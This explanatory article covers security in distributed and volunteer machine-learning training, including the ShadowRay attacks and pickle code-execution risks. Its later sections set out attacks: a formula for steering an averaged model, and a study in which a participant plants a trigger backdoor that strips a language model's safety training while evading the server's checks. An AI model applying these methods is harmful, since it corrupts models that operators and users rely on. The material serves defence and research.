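# Restricting Distributed Model Training to Authorised Contributors

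## Who runs whose code in shared training?

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on many computers. Large AI companies do this in data centres, where a single organisation controls every machine. Other groups pool computers that belong to different people or institutions, such as hobbyists with gaming graphics cards, university departments, hospitals and small firms. The people who start such a run usually cannot inspect the participating machines, whose owners usually did not write the software that runs on them. Many groups therefore restrict who may join a run, what each participant may do, and whose training code the machines will execute. Others admit anyone and try to check the work.

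The idea of pooling strangers' machines comes from volunteer computing, in which people let science projects run jobs on their idle home computers. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2018) describes these computers as "anonymous and untrusted". The jobs are mostly independent of one another, so a project can hand out and collect each one separately. Machines that train a single model have to keep exchanging results. Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*, found only a few earlier attempts at this with volunteers' machines when they set out to train a Bengali-language model with 40 volunteers.

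The operator is the person or group that starts a training run and sets its rules. A contributor supplies computing power to someone else's run, normally by installing a client, the program that connects a machine to the run. The contributor sends back an update, which is a set of numbers that change the model. A host is any machine that runs training code, whoever wrote it. A code submitter is anyone whose training code runs on other people's machines. One person can be both a contributor and a code submitter, but the two roles put different people at risk.

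### How machines share a training step

Here, a model means a long list of numbers called weights. In one training step, a computer runs a batch of examples through the model and measures how wrong the output is (the loss). It then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss (the gradient) and adjusts the weights accordingly. A large run repeats this many thousands of times.

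The commonest way to divide the work is data parallelism. Every participant holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a separate share of the examples, and the group then averages what the participants found. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet this way. At the start of a round all $R$ participants hold the same weights $\theta$. Participant $r$ trains alone for 30 steps, ends up with slightly different weights $\theta_r$, and sends out the difference $\Delta_r = \theta - \theta_r$. Everyone then computes

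$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Delta_r$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far the group moves. For most of the run $\alpha$ was 1, and the formula then reduces to the plain average of the participants' weights, if one leaves out the compression and rescaling that Lidin and colleagues applied to each $\Delta_r$. Each update in the average pulls on every weight of the next model with a strength of $1/R$.

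Participants take the 30 steps alone because their connections are slow. Inside a data centre, machines exchange gradients at every step. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Agora* that one such exchange, for a model with billions of weights, would take tens of minutes over a home connection of a few hundred megabits per second. Data parallelism also requires hardware that can hold the whole model. Participants in Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200 data-centre processors, so "anyone can join" applied only to people with that hardware.

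Avraham and colleagues lowered that bar with pipeline parallelism. They split a model of 8.6 billion weights into seven successive stages and gave each machine one stage. For each small batch, a coordinating program picks one machine per stage, sends the examples to the first, and carries the intermediate results from each machine to the next until the last stage computes the loss. The error signal then goes back along the same route, and each machine computes and keeps the gradient for its own layers. Several machines hold copies of each stage, and every 20 steps they average a rotating 5% of their weights to keep the copies from drifting apart. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines took part, most with consumer graphics cards. A contributor to a pipeline sends out both intermediate results and weights, which other people's machines then use in their own computations.

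### Three flows of trust

Code, updates and the model pass between parties who may know nothing about each other. Each of these transfers puts a different party at risk.

Anyone who runs another person's program on their machine takes a risk by trusting whoever wrote it. In a volunteer run, the operator writes the program and the volunteers take the risk, because they install a stranger's client on computers that may also hold their photographs and passwords. In a system that accepts training code from researchers, the owner of the machines takes the risk of running a stranger's code.

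Updates travel the other way, from contributors to the operator or directly to other contributors. A bad update can harm the recipient and everyone who loads the averaged weights, because the average includes it. A bad update can consist entirely of well-formed numbers that make the model worse, with no program in it.

That separation between code and numbers depends on software that treats incoming messages only as numbers, and some training software does not. The security policy of PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, warns that the library's distributed features accept connections from anywhere and "execute the workload sent without performing any checks". Anyone who can reach the network can therefore run arbitrary code with the privileges of the user who started the job. If an operator opened a plain PyTorch run to the internet, contributors could send programs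 as well as updates.

The operator is the one at risk when it sends the model to contributors, since a contributor who receives the full weights can copy them. How much this matters depends on the operator's plans. Lidin and colleagues published their weights under an open licence, so they had nothing to protect. Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, wants the value of a model to stay with the people who trained it, and a contributor who holds a single stage cannot copy the rest. Avraham and colleagues make the stronger claim that no single party ever possesses the full weights. That seems right for the contributors, but Pluralis itself ran the first and last stages, and its machines saved the checkpoints from which newcomers to the other stages started, so the company could presumably have assembled the full model.

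### Two meanings of "unknown code"

"Running code from unknown sources" can mean two different things. A stranger may submit code that runs on other people's machines, or may join as a contributor with an altered client. In the second case, the unknown code runs on the stranger's own computer, and other participants receive only its messages.

Confining submitted code on the host protects the host's files and network, but it does nothing about an altered client, which runs elsewhere. Inspecting updates may catch the altered client's bad numbers, but by then a submitted program may already have copied the host's files. Operators should therefore grant permission to contribute separately from permission to submit code. A researcher whose code an operator trusts may also have no hardware to offer.

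NVFLARE's *Identity Security*, part of the manual for NVIDIA's software for training across institutions, lists submitting a job and bringing one's own code as separate rights. In its sample policy, a lead researcher from any organisation may submit a job to the site, but may include custom code only if they belong to the organisation that owns the site. An ordinary member of a research team may submit jobs under certain conditions, but may never include their own code.

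People may alter a client without hostile intent. KataGo, a volunteer project that trains a Go-playing program, lets advanced users compile the client from source and runs a separate test server for people trying modified versions. The test server keeps their experiments out of the real training data.

### Four settings compared

The same three flows look different depending on who owns the machines and who writes the code.

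| Setting | Code | Updates or data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer run over the internet | The operator's client runs on contributors' machines | The operator and other contributors receive updates from people they may not know | Contributors receive all of it, or one slice |
| Federation of hospitals | Researchers' code runs on hospital machines, beside patient records | A central server receives updates from named hospitals | Every hospital receives it |
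| Shared university or company cluster | Each user's code runs on the institution's machines | A user's job receives messages from other machines on the internal network | It stays on the institution's machines unless a user copies it out |
| Volunteer game-playing network | The project's client runs on contributors' machines | The project receives finished games from account holders | Anyone may download it |

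Volunteer runs differ most in whom they admit. Lidin and colleagues name two other internet runs, INTELLECT-1 with 10 billion weights and Psyche Consilience with 40 billion, that took only participants on an allowlist, a list of permitted identities. Covenant-72B and the Agora run let anyone join without individual approval, which both groups call "permissionless" participation. Pluralis still let contributors hold only the middle stages of the model, and they could send weights for averaging but not do the averaging. Avraham and colleagues justify the averaging rule by reliability, since a machine that drops out partway through spoils its part of the average for everybody, and the run saw 669 arrivals and 607 departures. The rule also keeps strangers from running the machines that handle everyone else's weights.

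Hospitals use federated training because they cannot pool their records. In the United States, the health-privacy law HIPAA bars them from sharing patient data for purposes other than treatment, payment and healthcare operations (Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya, 2025, *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning*). A central server sends the model to each hospital, which trains it on its own records and returns only the updates. Strangers rarely take part, since under NVFLARE's *Terminologies and Roles* a single project administrator brings in the participants, and every site and user receives a certificate and a private key. Outside code is a bigger worry than outside participants, because a researcher's program runs beside records that the hospital may not release. NVFLARE therefore leaves each organisation to write and enforce its own policy, whereas older versions left enforcement to the central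 server.

In a university or company cluster, the institution owns the hardware and its students or employees are all code submitters, so there may be no contributors in the sense used here. The PyTorch warning still applies in full even though everyone has an account, because a colleague, or an intruder with a colleague's password, may be able to reach another user's training job over the internal network.

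Of the four, KataGo, the game-playing network, is closest to traditional volunteer computing. Volunteers run a client that plays games with a recent version of the model and uploads them as training data for later versions. They never send changes to the weights. This makes mistakes easier to repair, because each game is a separate record and the project can discard a suspicious one before training, whereas an update is hard to remove once it has been averaged with others. The project still depends heavily on a few people. About 1,520 users have uploaded some 106 million training games since November 2020, but in one week of late 2026 only 62 users were active, and a single account supplied 38% of the new games.

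### Four checks, and a lab with 50 volunteers

Operators can use four different checks, but people easily confuse them by calling them all "security". An invented example helps distinguish them.

Suppose a lab of four researchers wants to train a model for a minority language but has no cluster. Fifty volunteers with graphics cards at home offer to help. The lab writes the client and the volunteers install it. In every round, the lab averages the fifty updates, so each volunteer's update has a 2% weight in the result.

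When volunteer 17 connects, the lab needs to know that this is the same volunteer who registered. This check is called authentication, and it can use a password or a cryptographic key. Authorisation is the decision about what an identified participant may do. Here the lab lets volunteer 17 download the current model and send updates, but not send code to anybody else's machine.

Then volunteer 17 writes a faster routine for loading the training data and offers it to the lab. If the lab puts the routine into the client, it will run on 49 other people's home computers, so one of the researchers reads and tests it first. That is approval of code. It covers this version of this routine, and the next version will need another reading. (The volunteers also run everything the four researchers write themselves, and no amount of checking volunteers reduces that risk.)

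To check results, the lab can apply the update volunteer 17 sends back to a spare copy of the model and see whether the loss falls on a handful of examples. Lidin and colleagues used a similar test to choose which updates went into each round. They also compared how much a participant's update improved the model on the data assigned to that participant and on other data, to catch participants who had skipped their own work and copied someone else's.

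A volunteer can pass authentication, hold the right permissions, run only approved code and still send wrong results because of a faulty graphics card. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily, whether from malice or from a fault. The term is useful here because the lab often cannot tell a saboteur from a broken card.

In a Sybil attack, one party takes part under many identities. If volunteer 17 has secretly registered ten of the fifty accounts, all ten logins are genuine and each account stays within its permissions, but one person supplies 20% of the input to every average. The difficulty of the attack depends on what the lab requires at registration. If it requires only a username, a password and a working email address, as KataGo does, the attacker needs ten email addresses to register ten accounts.

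## What can unknown code do to the machines that run it?

A training job is an ordinary computer program. Someone writes a script, usually in the language Python, that loads data, builds a model and adjusts its weights, and the host carries out whatever the script contains. Nothing obliges the script to stick to training. If a few of its lines list the files on the disk and send them to a website, the host runs those too. The developers of Ray, an open-source system for spreading Python programs over many machines, warn in Ray's *Security* that their software makes no distinction between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection". (A rootkit hides an intruder on a machine, and an S3 bucket is a folder in Amazon's cloud storage.)

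### What the job's account can reach

The operating system ties each program to a user account and lets the program do whatever that account may do. Whoever set up the account had its owner in mind, and probably didn't consider who might write the scripts the owner would run. Training accounts also tend to have broad permissions, because ordinary training needs them.

| What the account usually reaches | Why training needs it | What a hostile job could do |
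|---|---|---|
| Files on the machine | Scripts, settings and logs sit there | Copy, change or delete them |
| Cloud credentials and access tokens | The job fetches data from online storage and saves results to it | Log in to other services as the owner |
| Private training data | The model learns from it | Send it elsewhere |
| Model weights | The job updates them | Copy them or tamper with them |
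| The local network | Machines exchange gradients over it | Look for other machines that trust this one |
| Costly processors | The job computes on them | Use them for the attacker's own work |

If the account has administrator rights, the job can also read other users' files, switch off monitoring and install software that survives a restart.

On a home computer, the client often runs under the same account the volunteer uses for everything else. *V-BOINC* (McGilvary, Barker and colleagues, 2013) describes this as a drawback of BOINC, since volunteers had to trust each project's server never to send a malicious program. Its remedy was to run the program inside a virtual machine, a kind of sandbox.

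### Two routes for a stranger's code

The obvious way for unknown code to reach a cluster is through an interface built to accept jobs. A cluster needs one because its users send work from their own laptops. Ray has a web dashboard, a service that takes submitted jobs, and a client for working on the cluster interactively. Ray's developers say that anyone who can reach the network ports of these services can run any code on the cluster, so an intruder with that access doesn't need to exploit a software flaw.

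The other route is harder to see, because the recipient believes they are opening data. To send a half-trained model and its settings to another machine, a program must turn them into a string of bytes, from which the receiving program rebuilds the original objects. Python's standard format for this is pickle. A pickle file is a list of small instructions for rebuilding an object, and one kind of instruction names a function for the loader to call. This is normally used to recreate unusual objects, but an attacker can write a file that names a function for running system commands. The loader will call that function and run the attacker's command before the recipient can inspect the result.

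A model saved as a pickle is thus effectively a program, and many PyTorch model files are pickles. Many messages between machines are pickles too. Ray relies heavily on cloudpickle, an extension of the format, to move Python objects around a cluster. Its developers list this as an implicit way to run code on the cluster.

In distributed software, it can be hard to say whether such a route is a flaw. Someone reported that PyTorch's RemoteModule, which lets one machine run part of a model held on another, would run code hidden in a message. Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063*, an entry on that report, records that several parties dispute it because they say PyTorch's distributed features are meant to work this way. (CVE numbers come from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.)

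### Formats that hold only numbers

One defence is to use a file format that contains no instructions. The best known is safetensors, which Hugging Face developed for model weights. A safetensors file has a short header, which lists each block of numbers by name, type, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader reads the header, checks it and copies the numbers into memory. The format cannot rebuild an arbitrary Python object, so the recipient needs their own code for the model and takes only the weights from the file. This removes the function call, though it is inconvenient for researchers who want to save everything at once.

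Restricted loading is a compromise for the many pickle files already in circulation. The `weights_only` setting in PyTorch's loading function limits it to simple types such as lists, dictionaries and arrays of numbers. The loader still follows a stranger's instructions, though, so the protection works only if it blocks every dangerous one. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch framework* describes a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a crafted file run code even when users had followed safety advice and turned the setting on. Every version up to 2.5.1 had the flaw, and the developers fixed it in 2.6.0. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes a different flaw, in which a crafted file corrupts the computer's memory while the restricted loader reads it and may run code that way.

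Some people scan pickle files before opening them. Picklescan, an open-source tool, parses a file and looks for suspicious functions. The Hacker News' *PyTorch* page reported in December 2025 that three critical flaws in the tool let malicious models through. A scanner has to recognise every harmful function, including those its author never thought of, because an attacker can use any that it misses.

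Data-only formats can fail too, if the program that reads them has a memory error. The *Security disclosure* for XGBoost, a library for training models made of decision trees, says that an altered array of numbers can make the library crash by reading memory it should not. A crash alone does not let an attacker run code, but attackers sometimes turn memory errors into code execution. Still, an attack on a data-only format needs a bug in the loader, while an attack through an unrestricted pickle works even without one.

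### What the frameworks' developers tell users

The developers of the main training libraries have mostly chosen speed and convenience over built-in security, and they tell users to keep strangers off the network. The security policy for PyTorch 2.6.0 describes the distributed features as "intended for internal communication only". TensorFlow's policy has long said much the same about its distributed server, and has also told users to treat models as programs. XGBoost's developers decided for performance reasons that the machines in a distributed job would neither authenticate one another nor encrypt their messages, and they recommend a secured network instead.

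Ray's developers give the strongest warning. They expect a safe network and trusted code, and say that encrypting traffic is no substitute for isolating the network. They also say that Ray does not isolate jobs on the same cluster from one another or control what each developer using it may do. They advise anyone who needs to separate jobs to run separate clusters.

The operator of a volunteer run over the internet cannot follow this advice, because the run has no internal network. They can put all the machines on an encrypted private network, but strangers would then be inside it. The run therefore needs its own messaging software that accepts only a narrow range of messages, a way to decide who may connect, or both.

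Hospitals have the network, but PyTorch's policy also tells users not to feed sensitive data to an untrusted model, even inside a sandbox. Federated training on patient records means feeding sensitive data to a model that someone else wrote. A hospital can follow the advice only if it has reason to trust the author or has examined the code, which helps explain why NVFLARE treats bringing one's own code as a separate right.

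### The attacks on Ray clusters

In November 2023, security researchers published five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, had fixed four by the end of that month. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was that the interface that accepts jobs required no login, and Anyscale did not change this.

Attackers used that interface over the following months, and possibly earlier. The main account is Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, from March 2024. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if they seem large. But its evidence is fairly direct, because Ray keeps a history of submitted jobs where the investigators could read what the attackers had run.

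The attackers mostly installed cryptocurrency miners, programs that earned them money by using the victims' processors. They also opened connections that let them run commands on the machines, and they copied files of scrambled passwords. Oligo found that database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, the messaging service Slack and the payment company Stripe were also exposed, but it did not show that the attackers used all of them. Many of the clusters ran with administrator rights. Oligo also pointed out that an intruder could have tampered with models during training, but described no case of it.

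The start date is uncertain. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack campaigns, gives September 2023. Oligo found the first miner's installation on 21 February 2024, but moved the possible start back to 5 September 2023 because a related internet address had been accepting connections since then. Accepting connections is weak evidence of a break-in, so the February date is better supported.

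The scale is uncertain too. Oligo's headline refers to thousands of compromised servers, while its text refers to hundreds of compromised clusters. *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 315 affected hosts on 28 March. The figures may differ partly because the firms counted different things, since a cluster can contain many machines and perhaps only one of them faces the internet. The safest reading is that hundreds of clusters were compromised.

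In *ShadowRay 2.0*, another Oligo investigation, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported a second campaign by new attackers, who were exploiting the same missing login in November 2025 and might have begun in September 2024. These attackers used Ray's own scheduler to start their program on every machine in a cluster, and used captured clusters to search for more. They limited mining to about 60% of a cluster's processors to avoid notice. One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent. On another victim's server, a shared drive held 240 gigabytes of source code, models and datasets. The attackers also took passwords that gave full control of a company's production database. When the code-hosting site GitHub removed their account on 17 November, they opened a new one within two hours.

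Lumelsky and Elbaz also found more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Only some of these servers were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised, and some were decoys that security researchers had set up to attract attackers.

### Was the missing login a flaw?

Anyscale defended leaving the interface open in its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It argued that Ray's purpose is to run arbitrary code for remote users. Anyone who can send a request to the dashboard is, in its view, already inside the security boundary, so they gain nothing from a "vulnerability" that lets them run code. Anyscale held that the boundary belongs outside the cluster, in the firewall. It also feared that a login would give users false confidence and lead them to neglect the firewall. Even so, it promised to add a login later as a second layer of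 defence.

The argument is sound for a cluster whose owner has read the manual and configured the network correctly, but many owners had not. Oligo blamed widely copied deployment templates, some of which made the dashboard listen on every network connection the machine had, and said that the industry experts it consulted did not know the job interface existed. The vulnerability's "disputed" label made things worse because many scanning tools skip disputed entries. After the first attacks, Anyscale released a tool for finding open ports, and its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* described the affected clusters as misconfigured. The same post mentions that the clusters Anyscale hosts for paying customers had authentication enabled, so the company evidently thought a login was worth having on machines it was responsible for.

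A later flaw undermines the argument even for careful owners. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, versions of Ray before 2.52.0 let a malicious website reach a developer's copy of Ray through the Firefox or Safari browser. The attack uses DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat a private address as part of the attacker's site. Even a correctly configured firewall doesn't stop the attack, because the request comes from the developer's own browser, inside the boundary. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as under active attack on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies until 20 August to fix it.

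### The login Ray has now

Ray added authentication in version 2.52.0, two years after Anyscale promised it. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced the feature three days after the report on the second campaign. When a cluster starts with authentication on, every machine and every user's client must present the same secret token, and Ray drops requests without it.

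Saglam called the feature "opt-out", but in version 2.52.0 it stayed off unless the operator turned it on. Someone registered that default as a new vulnerability, but the CVE programme withdrew the entry, partly because the default did not count as a vulnerability under the vendor's own security model (NVD, *CVE-2025-34351*, 2025). Version 2.59, from October 2026, turns the login on by default for single-machine clusters, and version 2.61 will do so for all clusters, according to Ray's manual. At the end of November, the newest release on PyPI, the main download site for Python software, was 2.60.1. A multi-machine cluster can therefore still start without a login, though Ray logs a warning when it does. Many users also run older versions. The most downloaded version in the quarter to early October was 2.56.1, according to pepy.tech's *ray* page, and that version has the login but leaves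 it off by default.

The token keeps out strangers who scan the internet for open dashboards, which would have stopped both campaigns as Oligo described them, but it protects much less against people who hold it. All users of a cluster share one token, so Ray cannot use it to tell them apart, and the operator cannot shut out one person without issuing a new token to everybody else. The token does not expire, and it travels unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. By default, it is stored in a readable file under the account that runs Ray. A submitted job that runs under that account could presumably read the file, so a person with permission to run one script might gain lasting access to the cluster. Ray's manual for the coming version still describes a shared token that does not expire.

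Ray's token provides crude authentication but no authorisation. Anyscale was right that a login does not make submitted code safe, but that was a poor reason for not having one.

### "Participants only exchange data"

Volunteers have a similar worry about their own computers. A collaborative project at Hugging Face trained a model to draw pictures from text descriptions. Its organisers told volunteers that participants exchange only data, such as gradients, statistics and weights, and never code. They also said that no other participant could run arbitrary code on a volunteer's computer.

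The promise covers the other participants but not the organisers, who wrote the code that every volunteer ran. The organisers acknowledged this in the same answer, comparing running their code to running any other open-source project. A volunteer who took the promise to mean "nobody can run code on my computer" would have misread it.

Even for other participants, the promise holds only if the client uses a data-only format for every message, not just for gradients. A new participant has to get the current weights, often from another participant, and the machines have to exchange their addresses and training progress. If the client loads any of these with unrestricted pickle, any participant who can send that message can run code on the machine that receives it. Calling a message "data" doesn't rule this out, because a pickled set of gradients can look like data and still run code when loaded.

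The client must also check that each block of numbers has the expected type and size before copying it into memory, or a malformed message may cause the sort of memory error that XGBoost's developers describe. It must never treat received text as a command or as the location of a program to fetch. Nor must it expose another service on the same machine that lets outsiders run code. Even if the client's gradient format is safe, starting a plain PyTorch or Ray service alongside it would let anyone able to connect run any code they liked.

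Volunteers also need genuine copies of the client and the software packages it depends on. If the client downloads fresh code whenever it starts, anyone who can change that code can run their own code on every volunteer's computer. This matters for a project like Hugging Face's, whose organisers suggested admitting volunteers by adding their accounts to the project's organisation on the company's website. If membership let volunteers edit the repository from which clients load their code, one volunteer could send code to all the others without putting any in a message, but read-only membership would prevent this.

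The assurance may still have been true. Apart from undiscovered bugs, it would hold if the client read every message as plain numbers and text and took its code from a fixed version that volunteers could not edit. But volunteers could not confirm this from the assurance alone, and few would have read the source code to check. Those who ran the organisers' notebook on a free service such as Google Colab risked less, because the code ran on Google's machine and could reach their own files only if they had connected them.

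## What can an unknown contributor do to the model?

A contributor can damage the model even if the client treats every message as plain numbers, so that nobody can run code on anyone else's machine, because those numbers become part of the model. Poisoning means corrupting a model with harmful data or updates. A poisoner may want to wreck the run or plant a hidden behaviour. A contributor who doesn't care how good the model is may also cheat, by claiming credit for work they skipped or copying weights the operator meant to keep private. Broken hardware and buggy software can do some of the same harm.

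### Steering an average

In the hypothetical lab with 50 volunteers, each update has a 2% weight in the average. This small weight limits a contributor's influence only if there is also a limit on the size of their update.

Take a model with a single weight, so that each update is one number. The lab averages $n$ updates, and $n-1$ honest contributors all send the same number $g$. An attacker who wants the average to equal some target $t$ sends

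$$x = n\cdot t-(n-1)\cdot g$$

and the average becomes

$$\frac{(n-1)\cdot g+x}{n}=\frac{(n-1)\cdot g+n\cdot t-(n-1)\cdot g}{n}=t$$

Part of $x$ cancels what everyone else sent, and the rest is $n$ times the target, so dividing by $n$ leaves the target.

Suppose 49 volunteers each send an update of 1, and the attacker wants the average of all 50 updates to be −1. The attacker sends −99, so the updates add up to 49 − 99 = −50 and average −1. The model moves as far as the volunteers intended, but in the opposite direction.

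A real model has billions of weights, but averaging treats each one separately, so the attacker can repeat the calculation for every weight and choose the whole model. With plain averaging and $\alpha = 1$, the new weights are $\theta$ minus the average update. An attacker who has trained their own model $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ aims for an average update of $t=\theta-\theta_{\text{bad}}$, and everyone begins the next round with $\theta_{\text{bad}}$.

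Honest updates differ in practice, so the attacker has to subtract their sum. They can know that sum exactly only if they see the others' updates before sending their own. An error in guessing the average of those updates shifts the result by almost the same amount. If the attacker above guesses that the others will send 0.9, they send −94.1, and the average comes out at −0.902. Someone who only wants to wreck the run can send any enormous number without guessing what the others will send.

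An update of −99 is easy to spot when the other 49 are all 1, and operators can cap the size of updates or use averaging rules that discount outliers. The attack is harder to spot when one person controls several accounts. If volunteer 17 controls ten of the fifty accounts, each needs to send only −9 to produce the same average of −1.

A faulty graphics card might also send −99, or the special value computers use for "not a number", which turns the whole average into "not a number" too. An accident can therefore ruin a round as thoroughly as sabotage, so a ruined average is little evidence of intent. But an accident is very unlikely to replace the model with a different one that works, so a working model with somebody else's behaviour in it is strong evidence of malice.

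### Hidden behaviour and weakened safety training

The operator will probably notice a ruined model, because its loss rises sharply. A more patient attacker leaves ordinary performance alone and plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd word. In recent experiments, these attacks usually target safety training, which teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests.

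Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Cloud*, tested whether one hostile participant could do this when all the others were honest. The training was spread over distant sites, with participants keeping their data and exchanging only model updates. It started from three popular models that had already had safety training. In a blog post of the same title, marsggbo identifies these as LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models, and compares the setting to INTELLECT-1, in which participants train alone for a while before averaging.

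The server in their setup could use two defences. The Task Performance Check tests a submitted update on ordinary tasks and discards it if the score is low. Malicious Output Scrutiny asks the uploaded model harmful questions and checks for harmful answers. Both worked well against a simple attack, in which the participant just trains their copy to answer harmful questions. The server's own harmful questions expose such a copy, and the crude training may also make it worse at ordinary tasks.

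Tang and colleagues then built an attack to get past both the performance check and the scrutiny. To pass the performance check, the hostile participant added a penalty during training that held back large changes to the model. In their 2025 workshop version, Tang and colleagues call this Fisher regularisation, a method that estimates how much the model's existing skills depend on each weight and protects the important ones. To pass the scrutiny, the participant trained the model to give harmful answers to harmful questions that contained the trigger, and to refuse harmful questions that didn't. A server that doesn't know the trigger therefore gets refusals when it tests the model with harmful questions.

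In the final paper, the attack succeeded 80% of the time without reducing ordinary performance, and the defences detected it only 7% of the time. These figures are the safest to use. The workshop version, which covered LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, reports success above 70% with "a few attackers" and detection below 5%, while marsggbo gives 74–93% success and detection below 5%.

The attacker needed to know fairly little. Every participant in this kind of training receives the current weights. The attacker also needs a collection of harmful questions and answers, and some examples of the ordinary task to identify which skills to protect. The method does not seem to require the other participants' data. But the attack targets two particular kinds of check, so its success depends on the attacker knowing or guessing what sort of check the server runs. An operator who kept an unusual test secret might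 do better than 7%.

The trigger probably survives averaging because honest participants never use it, so their updates do little to reinforce or erase the model's response to it. Each update counts for less when there are more participants, so the 80% may not hold in a much larger run. Repeated attacks also give the operator more chances to detect one. If each malicious update had an independent 7% chance of detection, the operator would have about an even chance of catching at least one in ten rounds. The rounds are probably not independent, though, because an update that resembles one the server has already passed will tend to pass too. Catching an attacker also achieves little if they can rejoin under another name.

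Attackers can also weaken safety training without any trigger. In a study by Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025), malicious participants automatically generated harmful examples and trained on them during shared fine-tuning, the later stage in which an already trained model learns to follow instructions. The attack cut the model's safety rate by 70%, and many existing defences failed to stop it.

*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It examines updates made with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Updates from honest and malicious participants differed enough for small classifiers to separate them. This doesn't contradict Tang and colleagues, whose server checked how a submitted model behaved rather than the update itself. But a classifier learns from attacks its makers already have, and an attacker who knows about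 it can try to make an update look ordinary, much as Tang and colleagues did with their server's tests.

Some runs exchange text instead of weights. In a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Participants can divide the work by generating answers separately and sharing them. *Hail to the Thief* (2026) describes attacks in which hostile participants share poisoned answers to maths and coding questions, with success rates of up to 100% within as few as 50 training iterations. GRPO rewards an answer as a whole, so training can reinforce a harmful passage along with the correct solution beside it. Two defences stopped every attack but one. The first checks how probable the text is under the model itself, and the second uses another language model to judge it. The remaining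 attack used correct but needlessly long answers, which waste everyone's computing time but could also come from an honest participant with a long-winded model.

### Holding one slice of the model

Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, explain why holding one stage of a pipeline differs from sending a gradient to be averaged. In data parallelism, every participant works on the same weights, so the operator can compare their updates and look for outliers. In a single pipeline, only one machine computes each stage, so the next machine has nothing to compare its results with and must build on whatever it receives. Intermediate results also vary more with the training examples than gradients do, which makes abnormal ones harder to recognise. A wrong result is not diluted by averaging, as one gradient among 50 would be, and it corrupts everything computed after it for that batch.

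Lu and colleagues split each model across six machines and used one of them to attack the training. In the forward attack, that machine reversed the sign of its intermediate results. In the backward attack, it passed back random noise instead of the error signal. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less accurately. A perplexity of 40 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely words.

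With an attack rate of 0.7, the forward attack raised the perplexity of a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights from 40 to 2,504 on Wikipedia text, and the backward attack raised it to 788. The results at a rate of 0.3 were erratic. Perplexity on web text reached 989 under the forward attack, but perplexity on Wikipedia text under the backward attack was 25, better than the unattacked model's 40. Lu and colleagues suspect that the unattacked model had trained for too long and begun to memorise its examples. That would make it a poor baseline for small differences, but overtraining can't explain a rise to 2,504.

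To detect tampering, Lu and colleagues have each machine keep a copy of the previous machine's layers. It receives the previous machine's input and output, repeats the calculation and compares the results. A further connection from two stages back confirms that the input is genuine, because a dishonest machine could otherwise send a false input with a matching output. They argue that this catches every instance of tampering, though their experiments did not test detection separately. When a machine raises an alarm, either the previous machine has tampered with its output or the alarm is false, so the system skips both stages for that batch.

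The guarantee depends on generous assumptions: the first and last stages are trustworthy because they belong to the data's owner, the central server that passes messages between stages is immune to attack, and only one stage is malicious. If one person controls two neighbouring stages under different names, the second can approve the first's false results, and later machines will find nothing inconsistent. The results must also match, but different graphics cards often round the same calculation slightly differently. An operator who requires an exact match will accuse honest people, while one who allows some difference lets attackers make small changes undetected. Each machine must also do much of its neighbour's work as well as its own.

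*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the duplicated work by placing trusted verifier machines between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the messages from its stage and flags any message that is unusually far from that average on any of four measures. A machine that deviates slightly gets several warnings, which expire after a period of good behaviour, but one that sends a wildly wrong message is banned immediately. In the main experiments, 128 machines trained a model with 600 million weights. A quarter of the machines at each stage were malicious, though only a quarter of those attacked at the same time.

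| What malicious machines sent | Final loss without checks | Final loss with checks | Malicious machines caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values (no attack) | 3.82 | 3.82 | – |
| Zeros as intermediate results | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Intermediate results from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Random noise as error signals | 9.60 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Zeros as error signals | 3.94 | 3.83 | 100% |
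| Error signals with 1% of signs reversed | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

The checks missed the last attack completely, but it did much less damage than most of the others. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an attacker who stays below the detection threshold can distort the result only in proportion to that threshold.

The verification method assumes that fewer than half the machines at each stage are malicious and that the first and last stages are honest. It also assumes that every machine is honest during a warm-up of about 1,000 steps, while the verifiers learn what normal messages look like, so an operator has to start with contributors they already trust. Verifiers can also flag honest machines. In one test with a larger model, only 37.5% of the machines flagged were malicious.

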